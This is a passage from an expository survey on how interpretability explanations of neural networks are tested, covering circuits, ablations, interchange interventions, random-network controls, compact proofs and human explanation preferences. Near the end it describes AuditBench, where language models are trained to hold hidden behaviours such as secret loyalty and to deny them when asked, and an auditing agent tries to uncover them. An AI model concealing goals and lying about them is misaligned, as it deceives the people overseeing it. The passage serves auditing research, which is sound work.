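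Philosophers call this overdetermination: two causes are present, and either alone would be enough. This is a problem for Craver's test, which counts a part as belonging to the mechanism only if changing the part changes the behaviour. Changing either copy alone leaves the answers the same, so by this test neither copy belongs. Yet three circuits compute XOR perfectly, and they consist of the sum unit with the first copy, with the second copy, or with both.

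Real language models have components that compensate for one another. Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup components in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. This differs from overdetermination, because a backup may contribute little until the usual component fails. Disabling one component at a time can make the two cases look alike, so researchers also need to measure what each component contributes when nothing is disabled.

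### Different circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that perform the same task perfectly but share only 4.1 per cent of their combined parts. The task is to name the right person. After "When Ana and Ben had eaten, Ben gave the bill to", for example, the model should continue with "Ana". The result challenges the assumption that each task has only one circuit, which researchers often imply by writing of "the circuit" for a task.

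Low overlap alone does not show that the subnetworks work differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence. For example, if A B C D appears and A B C appears later, the right continuation is D. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words or word fragments were in the training data, with four frequency bands and a mixed sample. They ran an automated search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 subnetworks, or circuits.

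The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Patching showed that the models' internal activity was interchangeable between bands. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable circuits. They call differences in structure with no corresponding difference in function "phantom specialization".

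A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference if it existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and using a memorised table after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results like those for copying.

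The result also depended on how the researchers ran a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Keeping them all raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and hid differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

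Their test could have missed an advantage smaller than 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. They also didn't look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that different circuits can belong to one mechanism, but both tasks are narrow and the models are small by current standards.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

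Another common kind of evidence is that changing a group of neurons changes the model's answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

In Yavuz's main study, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The main character is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer "Simba". Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

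Changing the preferred answer rarely required the whole group. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The table leaves out questions on which even the full group failed to change it.

| Model | Questions on which separate subsets each changed the answer |
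| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

These results do not show that the models contain rival mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead over the alternative by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four will reverse it, and the 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the lead is 6.5, reversing it takes seven, and any two groups of seven must overlap, even though each neuron does the same thing as before.

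Consistent with this, Yavuz found that separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. In each model, adding the effects of single neurons also predicted the effects of groups fairly well. However, he chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for one model, and describes this analysis as exploratory.

In a separate study with a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter when the model chose between two possible capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, but resampling, which replaces their values with those from other questions about capitals, had almost no effect. The neurons' activity hardly varied between questions, so setting it to zero removed something the model relied on, but probably nothing specific to Paris. Setting the activity to zero tests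 whether the model depends on it at all, while resampling tests whether the model depends on the activity from this question, and researchers who report only that the neurons matter hide that difference.

These are pilot results. The main study used at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz judged the separate subsets by the model's scores without checking the text it would generate. He also changed several definitions after seeing data. One change, a correction for exact ties, reduced the Qwen3-1.7B figure from 4 of 10 to 3 of 10. He considered only subsets of the 12 neurons he had selected, so he could not find alternatives elsewhere in the model.

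### What follows if several explanations pass

Realists can answer that the standards are too weak and that researchers should add constraints. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state and to give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. The work on permutations supports this reply, since a stricter test distinguished accounts that earlier interventions had not. But leaving only one explanation is not enough to justify a constraint. For instance, preferring the smallest circuit would not show that the network uses it, and Méloux and colleagues found that even this preference did not single out one explanation.

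Another realist answer is to treat redundancy as part of the mechanism. On this view, an explanation of the network with two "both" units is incomplete if it mentions only one. This answer fits the interchangeable circuits in the Pythia models well, but it works less well if the explanations describe different algorithms rather than copies of the same part. Méloux and colleagues point to a possible parallel in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

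Realism would gain support if stricter tests kept eliminating explanations until those left differed only in their labels. It would lose support if two explanations passed every possible intervention and no relabelling could turn one into the other. The second result would count particularly against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique. None of the studies of language models described here comes close to testing this, because they compare circuits or groups of neurons and do not list the algorithms that could explain them.

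Pragmatists don't need a unique explanation. They will accept either of two explanations that predict a network's behaviour and help people control it equally well. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which one team warned that another team's method of intervening might activate a normally dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. The second team replied, among other things, that its explanation still allowed prediction and control.

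This reply depends on the rivals being equally useful for the purpose at hand. Suppose an engineer wants to remove the "both" unit's effect from the XOR network that has two copies of that unit. The engineer may find a perfect circuit containing one copy, disable that copy and see no change because the other copy still works. With an explanation that included both copies, the engineer would have known to disable both. Pragmatism would gain support if rival explanations remained equally useful when people edited networks or used them in new conditions. If the explanations often led to different decisions, pragmatists would have a practical reason to look for the mechanism.

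People who think that moral and social values may help set the standard of evidence can say that any choice the evidence leaves open needs a reason. Suppose two explanations fit all the evidence equally well but differ on which part of a chatbot leaks private data, and the company can monitor only one part. The company can consider who would be harmed if it monitored the wrong part. A defender of the value-free ideal will answer that the researchers can report the tie and leave the decision to the company.

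Researchers can give that answer only if they know about the tie. An automated search that returns one circuit has already discarded the others, often because someone chose a particular threshold or ran the search only once. If the discarded circuits would have led to different decisions, that choice could affect people even though it looked purely technical. The case for using values to choose an explanation would be strongest if no feasible test could break such ties and the rival explanations put different people at risk. Researchers would not need values to choose if further tests broke the ties or if the explanations differed only in their labels.

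## How explanatory claims are tested, and what each test can miss

If several incompatible explanations of a network pass the same test, the test may be too easy. How to improve it depends on which mistakes it misses, since different tests catch different mistakes. An explanation can match a network's outputs but get the steps wrong. A method can also produce explanations for networks that have learned nothing, or overlook a mechanism that is there. A few researchers have also used explanations to prove guarantees about how well a network performs.

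### Criteria for a circuit

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses for the naming task described in the previous section. They settled on 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, and judged this circuit by three criteria. In the notation used here, M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and F is a score such as the share of right answers. F(C) is the score when researchers ablate everything outside C. M∖K and C∖K are the network and the circuit after researchers also ablate a set of parts K.

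- **Faithfulness.** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness.** For every set K of parts in the circuit, F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K). In other words, damage affects the circuit as it affects the network.
- **Minimality.** For every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of the circuit's other parts such that ablating v on top of K changes the circuit's score considerably.

Faithfulness in this sense is a kind of behavioural faithfulness, since it compares scores and not steps.

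The XOR network with two copies of the "both" unit shows why faithfulness is not enough. The sum unit and the first copy form a circuit that gets all four inputs right. But with the first copy ablated, the circuit gets only three right, while the full network still gets all four because it has the second copy. The circuit is therefore faithful but incomplete. A circuit with the sum unit and both copies is complete. It is also minimal, because ablating the second copy after the first lowers the score, even though ablating the second alone changes nothing. An idle unit would fail the minimality test, because removing it never changes the score, whichever other units are ablated first.

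Wang's circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Completeness was harder to check because the circuit's 26 heads have 67,108,864 subsets. The team tested some of these and searched for sets that would expose a difference between the circuit and the model. It found some and concluded that its account still had gaps.

None of the three criteria tests whether researchers have described the parts correctly. Someone could find exactly the right heads, misdescribe what each one does, and still meet all three.

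### How the ablation and the score change the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly unimportant details of the ablation. The original XOR network, with one "both" unit, is small enough to show how this happens. Suppose someone claims that the sum unit is the whole circuit. To test this, we ablate the "both" unit, whose average over the four inputs is 1/4, and compare the remaining network with the full one.

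| Replacement for the "both" unit's value | Right answers | Average squared error in the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 75% | 1 |
| Its average, 1/4 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Its value on a randomly chosen input | 69% | 1.5 |

The circuit looks best with zero and worst with the average when judged by right answers, but best with the average when judged by squared error. The average does worst on right answers because it lowers every output by one half, so an input with a single 1 gives exactly one half, which no longer counts as a yes. All six numbers are correct, but a researcher who reported only one of them would mislead readers.

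Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because the choice of ablation partly determines the circuit's task. If researchers replace each head's activity with its average over sentences of the same form, the rest of the model still supplies whatever those sentences have in common, and the circuit only has to supply the names. If they replace the activity with zero instead, the circuit has to supply everything, including the grammar.

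The choice of metric can also hide components. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared ways of patching language models and found that researchers who measure the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against it, because a probability already close to zero has little room to fall. The difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers has no such floor, so it reveals those components.

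The studies by Bayat Makou and colleagues and by Yavuz in the previous section showed that such choices can also change a conclusion. A circuit that scores well under several reasonable ablations is therefore more convincing than one that scores well under the ablation its discoverers chose.

### Exchanging the contents of a part

Ablation can show that a part matters, but to test a claim about what the part represents, researchers exchange its contents and predict the result. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined for causal models in general and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects.

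Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Someone claims that it first computes a + b, stores the result in a group of units G, and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 2, 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 4, 5, 7, and record the activity of G. If the claim is right, this activity stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but give G the recorded activity.
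4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If G holds something else, the answer will be different.

| What G holds | Answer after the exchange |
| --- | --- |
| a + b | 12 |
| a alone | 9 |
| b + c | 13 |
| The whole sum | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

Some pairs of inputs cannot distinguish the claim from G having no effect. With 2, 1, 7 as the source, for example, a + b is 3 for both inputs, so the predicted answer is 6 either way. Researchers therefore repeat the exchange with many pairs of inputs. The share of exchanges in which the network gives the answer the claim predicts is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

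Interventions on single parts can also settle some cases that the usual faithfulness test cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which two nodes each copy the same input bit and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing either node alone is perfectly faithful, and so is a circuit containing both. Asking for the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two nodes are interchangeable. But if one node is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit containing only the other node predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every such result correctly. The paper proves that adding questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations.

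A quantity such as a + b is usually spread over many units, so researchers apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, to a layer's activity, exchange some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back. They train the map, which is usually linear (a rotation, for example), so that as many exchanges as possible give the predicted answer.

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that such exchanges can mislead. Suppose one unit, U, is 1 for French text and 0 for English but has no effect on the output, while another unit, V, affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. A researcher chooses the direction that weights U and V equally and exchanges the activity along it, with French text as the source and English text as the base. U and V both change from 0 to 0.5. The output changes, but only because the exchange gave V a value it never has in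 normal use. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to distinguish French from English. Exchanging the activity of U and V separately would have revealed the error, as would checking whether the new activity resembles anything the network normally produces.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also check a method by applying it to a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism they claim to have found. If the method detects the mechanism there too, the original finding is only weak evidence for it.

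The best-known early example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. Saliency maps are the heat maps that feature attribution produces for image classifiers. Adebayo's team replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Some methods' maps changed, as they should when a network loses what it has learned. But the maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation looked much the same even after the later layers were randomized. These maps mostly traced edges in the image, so they still outlined the objects and would have convinced anyone who judged them by eye.

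In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar check to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several randomised versions of each. In one version, they randomised every weight but kept the original mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment at the input and output. A third version used the weights from before training began.

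Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on all these versions and scored 100 features from each. To score a feature, a second language model was given passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of what the feature responded to. Using only that description, the second model then had to distinguish passages with the active words marked from passages with other words marked. The autoencoders for random networks often scored about as well as those for trained networks, particularly when the networks were large.

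When Heap and colleagues gave a trained network a new random embedding each time a word occurred, the scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method was not simply broken. In the randomised networks, by contrast, a given word always enters as the same list of numbers, so it can leave a recognisable trace even if the weights are random. An autoencoder can pick up that trace, so the description "active on the word 'cat'" may be true of a random network.

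A random network is therefore a suitable null model for the claim that training produced a feature or that the feature represents something abstract, but not for the claim that a feature responds to one word. Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate trained networks from random ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks, and they cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

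Researchers can also randomise the method instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary autoencoders with versions that keep parts of the dictionary random, and the random versions do nearly as well on several standard measures. This control addresses a different worry, that any large dictionary will score well on these measures, whether or not its features are the right ones.

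### When the alignment map is too flexible

Interventions can also have this problem, even though they change what the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any alignment map, however complicated, they can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

The three-number network shows roughly why. Suppose every input leaves its own pattern of activity in a layer. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, translating the pattern for 1, 2, 3 into the value a + b = 3. When the exchange changes that value to 9, the map translates it back into some pattern that makes the later layers output 12. Every exchange comes out as the claim predicts, even if nothing in the network adds a and b. The theorem has a few other conditions, such as that every output is reachable from every layer,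 but Sutter and colleagues consider them reasonable for real networks.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained maps for the naming task on Pythia models and tested the maps on exchanges not used in training. The algorithm they tested identifies which of two orders the names come in and chooses the answer accordingly. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size.

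Linear maps did better as a test. For the model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training. But a researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is growing evidence of exceptions. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who restrict the map may miss a real mechanism, but without restrictions they can find a mechanism anywhere. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

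Researchers can partly address this by training the same kind of map on a random version of the network and reporting both accuracies. If a linear map reaches 95 per cent on the trained network and 50 per cent on the random one, the difference is evidence of something the network learned in training. If a non-linear map reaches 100 per cent on both, its score is no evidence for the algorithm.

### A statistical test, and four kinds of failure

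*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. Researchers make B randomised versions of a network, apply the same method to each, and count how many score at least as well as the real network. If n of them do, the p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that a random network would rarely score as well as the real one. If none of 100 random versions matches the real network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If eight match it, p is 9/101, or about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty versions can be enough to get below that threshold, since p is 1/21, or about 0.048, when none of them matches.

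The paper begins with a randomised version of BERT, a 2018 language model, which processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The correlations arose partly by chance because many components were tested. Among 600 components unrelated to sentiment, about 30 will pass a 5 per cent threshold by luck. A standard statistical correction removes such findings but not the probe's success, which can come from information in the words that random layers preserve.

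The paper then applies the test to trained networks, with 100 random versions each time.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
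| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Even the embeddings do much better | The final layers are significantly better |

In the third study, the random versions kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers therefore add something, but a researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would credit them with much that was already in the embeddings.

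The result for film reviews shows that doing better than guessing is very weak evidence. It doesn't show that BERT computes nothing about sentiment. The study used 1,000 sentences and a simple probe on averaged activity, and a more sensitive test might have found a difference. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers.

Random networks can't expose every kind of error, and the paper separates four kinds of failure that people often lump together:

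- **Estimation error.** The finding depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or on how many comparisons someone made. Repeating the study or correcting for the comparisons can expose it.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly. For example, no rule that adds up weighted inputs and applies a cut-off gets more than three of the four XOR cases right. A high error for the best explanation gives this away.
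- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data of the same sort will not help, though a different intervention might.
- **Mismatch between measure and claim.** The researchers measured one thing and drew a conclusion about another, for instance by treating a probe's success as proof that the network computes a concept.

Joshi and colleagues analyse the last kind with the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusal from the activity in a layer, they know that the layer contains information about refusal. If changing that activity changes how often the chatbot refuses, they know that the change has this effect on the prompts they tried. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. A claim about what would have made the chatbot refuse one particular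 prompt needs further evidence. Joshi and colleagues find such mismatches between claims and evidence in common practice. For example, researchers call a circuit a key cause of a behaviour when they know only that ablating it changed the behaviour on their prompts.

Claudia Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit and not on the rest of the model, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The results for the hand-built circuits are some evidence that the tests work, because the right answer was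 known in those cases. The mixed results for the other circuits are harder to interpret, because those circuits may be wrong, or trained networks may not divide as cleanly as the criteria require.

### Systems whose workings are known

A method can also fail by missing a mechanism or misdescribing it. To check for this, researchers need a system they already understand. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from early home computers and game consoles, down to its roughly 3,500 transistors. They had it run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

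One of these methods was to disable each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain region. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Disabling any one of the rest stopped only one or two games, in some cases only Donkey Kong. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it happens to depend on an operation that no longer works. From these results, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

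Another method gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, as the activity of visual neurons varies with features of an image. But those transistors had no direct role in displaying the pixel.

The disabling experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong needs those transistors. Such a transistor would even pass Craver's test for belonging to a mechanism, because disabling it stops the game and running the game makes it switch. But it would be a mistake to infer the transistor's function from these results. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a chip in many ways, and an experimenter would probably have learned more by comparing single instructions instead of whole games. But someone who doesn't know how the chip works would not know to compare instructions, which supports their broader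 point.

Researchers can test explanation methods on neural networks whose mechanism they built in themselves. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. These weights are unlike those that training produces, so a method that does well on them could still do badly on real models. *InterpBench* (2024) reduces this problem by training networks to follow a chosen circuit, which makes their weights more realistic.

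*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods mostly on ordinary language models. One part tests how well methods find circuits. The other tests how well they locate the variables of an algorithm that the researchers specify in advance. Trained alignment maps did best in this second part, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. This agrees with the studies of probes described earlier. But the benchmark scores this part by interchange interventions, and researchers train alignment maps to do well at those. The result shows which method finds places where the interventions work, which isn't quite the same as finding a mechanism known to be there.

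Artificial data avoid that difficulty because researchers choose the features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used such data in the test mentioned in the discussion of pragmatism, and leading designs missed most of the known features.

Researchers can also plant a behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent used various tools to try to discover these behaviours. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and collected the replies. Some tools that worked well when tested alone were of little help to the agent. These results concern finding a behaviour, not explaining how it works, and a behaviour that researchers add by extra training may be easier or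 harder to find than one that arises by itself. A method's success with a planted mechanism therefore gives only limited confidence that it will work in other cases, though a method that fails to find one has a clear fault.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

All of these tests rely on samples of inputs or interventions, so an explanation can pass them and fail on a case that nobody tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to name the largest of K numbers, then used explanations of the networks to prove lower bounds on their accuracy across all possible inputs.

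The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, that takes 64⁴, or 16,777,216, runs. The result is exact, but getting it requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses an explanation, for example that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program uses the weights to check how far this is true and to calculate the most harm the rest of the computation could do.

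In an invented example, the right answer would lead every other answer by at least 10 points if the network attended only to the largest number. The network also gives some attention to each of the other three numbers, which reduces the lead. The program calculates from the weights that each number reduces it by at most 2 points if it is far below the largest, and by at most 4 points if it is close.

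- If all three numbers are far below, the lead is at least 10 − 6 = 4, so the network must be right.
- If all three are close, the calculation gives 10 − 12 = −2. The network may still be right, but the program has not proved it.

The program counts only inputs for which the lead is certain to be positive. If these make up 90 per cent of all inputs, the network's accuracy is at least 90 per cent. The program needs less computation because each reduction in the lead depends on only two numbers, the largest and one other, and there are only 64 × 64 = 4,096 such pairs.

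Researchers judge a proof of this kind by its tightness and its length. Tightness is how close the proven bound comes to the true accuracy. If the network in the example is right 99 per cent of the time, the bound falls 9 points short. Length is how much computation the proof needs. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound but makes the proof very long, while a careless shortcut shortens the proof but leaves the bound useless. An explanation that captures what the network does should allow a short proof with a tight bound.

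Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random starting points, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. Wu and colleagues used the same approach to compare rival explanations in their work on permutations, described in the previous section.

The method's main attraction is that a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks everything against the weights. A mistake in the explanation only weakens the bound. But Wu and colleagues cautioned that a weak bound doesn't prove an explanation is false.

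So far the method has worked only on a very small scale. Gross and colleagues studied transformers that had one layer and lacked some standard components. They could not shorten the proof much for the part of the network that determines what the attention heads copy to the output. The proofs also did not lead them to any fundamentally new insight into the networks.

They say a key obstacle to going further is that small errors with no apparent structure add up. An explanation usually treats many minor effects as noise, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the worst direction. A hundred effects of up to 0.1 points each could together remove 10 points, the entire lead in the example. If their directions were random, they would typically change the lead by only about 1 point. For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, which might make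 the method practical but would no longer provide a guarantee.

A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer and of the inputs it covers. This is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has such a definition for a helpful or honest chatbot reply, so for now even a much more efficient proof method could guarantee only narrower properties.

### The tests compared

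| Test | Error it can expose | Error it leaves | Judgement it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit faithfulness | Missing parts that the behaviour needs | Overlooked backups; a wrong account of what the parts do | Replacement value, score, and how close is close enough |
| Completeness and minimality | Overlooked backups; idle parts | A wrong account of what the parts do; differences in subsets nobody tried | Which subsets to try, and how large a change counts |
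| Interchange interventions | A wrong account of what a part represents | Effects that the intervention itself creates; rival algorithms that also pass | Pairs of inputs, permitted alignment maps, and required accuracy |
| Comparison with random networks | Findings that come from the data, the design of the network or chance | Rival explanations of what training added | Which weights to randomise, what to measure, and the p-value to require |
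| Known or planted mechanisms | Methods that miss or misdescribe a mechanism | Failures that occur only in naturally trained networks | Whether the test case is realistic, and how much a method must find |
| Compact proofs | Explanations that omit or misstate something that matters to performance | Correct explanations with weak bounds; behaviour on inputs outside the proof | Range of inputs, definition of a right answer, required bound, and acceptable length |

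## How researchers and users in fact choose explanations

Many people accept an explanation without testing it because it is simple, detailed or familiar. Psychologists have studied these preferences in experiments, mostly with everyday or invented topics rather than neural networks. The results help show whether the explanations people prefer are more likely to be true.

### Simple explanations and probable ones

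Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine they were doctors on a planet of 750 aliens and to explain one alien's two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, and two other diseases could cause one each. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

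That choice can be sensible, because if all three diseases are equally rare, having two at once is less likely than having one. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease, using different numbers in each of eight versions. In one version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, and 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the probability of the single disease is about 6.7 per cent and the probability of the pair is 268/750 × 280/750, or about 13.3 per cent, which is twice as high. Over all eight versions, 71 per cent of the students chose the single disease. More than a third chose it even when the pair was ten times as likely.

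The students did take account of how common the diseases were. As a group, they chose roughly as if they had used the numbers correctly but had begun by thinking a single disease four times as likely as the pair. When the numbers made the pair twice as likely, this starting belief would give odds of 4 to 2 for the single disease, so about two-thirds of the students would be expected to choose it. Nothing in the story justified the factor of four, since the students already knew how common each disease was. On the next page, 69 per cent solved a similar problem, so most could do the calculation.

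Lombrozo had asked for the most satisfying explanation, so a student who chose the single disease did not necessarily believe it. But about half of the students gave probability as the reason for their choice, including some who had chosen the less probable explanation. In a third experiment, students watched examples of aliens with each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. Those who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was, so their preference for simplicity had distorted their view of the evidence. A fourth experiment showed that people choose the more complex explanation when the probabilities clearly favour it.

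People do not always prefer simple explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, reports a strong preference for simple explanations when the causes have to explain two independent effects, a modest one when they explain a single effect, and a preference for complex explanations under a third arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, suggest that people use two opposing rules of thumb, taking simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with and complexity as a sign that it will fit the data well.

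How simple an explanation seems also depends on what people count. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the number of causes in an explanation from the number that the explanation leaves unexplained. A chain in which one disease causes a second has two causes, but only the first is unexplained. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders similarly choose whether to count active features or bits.

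Computer scientists have proposed formulas for picking the best explanation of an event, often defending them with their own intuitions. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) compared four of these formulas with other people's judgements. Two of the formulas rank explanations by their probability given the evidence. The third ranks them by how well they predict the evidence compared with rival explanations, and the fourth by how much bringing about the causes would raise the probability of the event.

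A more probable statement can be a worse explanation. Suppose one person in a hundred has an infection that always causes fever, 4 per cent of everyone else has a fever for other reasons, and half of all people drink coffee, which has no effect on fever. A patient with a fever has a 20 per cent chance of having the infection and a 50 per cent chance of being a coffee drinker. She is more likely to drink coffee than to have the infection, but drinking coffee does not explain her fever. The infection would explain it, because it raises the probability of a fever from about 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

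Pacer and colleagues had 109 people write their own explanations and 165 others rate explanations from a list. The two formulas based on probability fitted people's responses worst in both experiments. When people explained a disease by a genetic risk and a missed vaccination, the causal formula's ranking correlated at 0.93 with how often people gave each explanation, while neither probability formula exceeded 0.41.

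In a second system, with four possible causes, none of the formulas predicted people's own explanations well. 40 per cent of people named one cause that was sufficient by itself, and 43 per cent named a pair of causes that were sufficient only together, although the pair was more complex and less probable. People are often right to want more from an explanation than high probability, but the explanation they call best may then not be the one most likely to be true.

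### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as sewing machines and crossbows. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of how some of them worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, because people discovered gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots more accurately, so the illusion was not simply general overconfidence.

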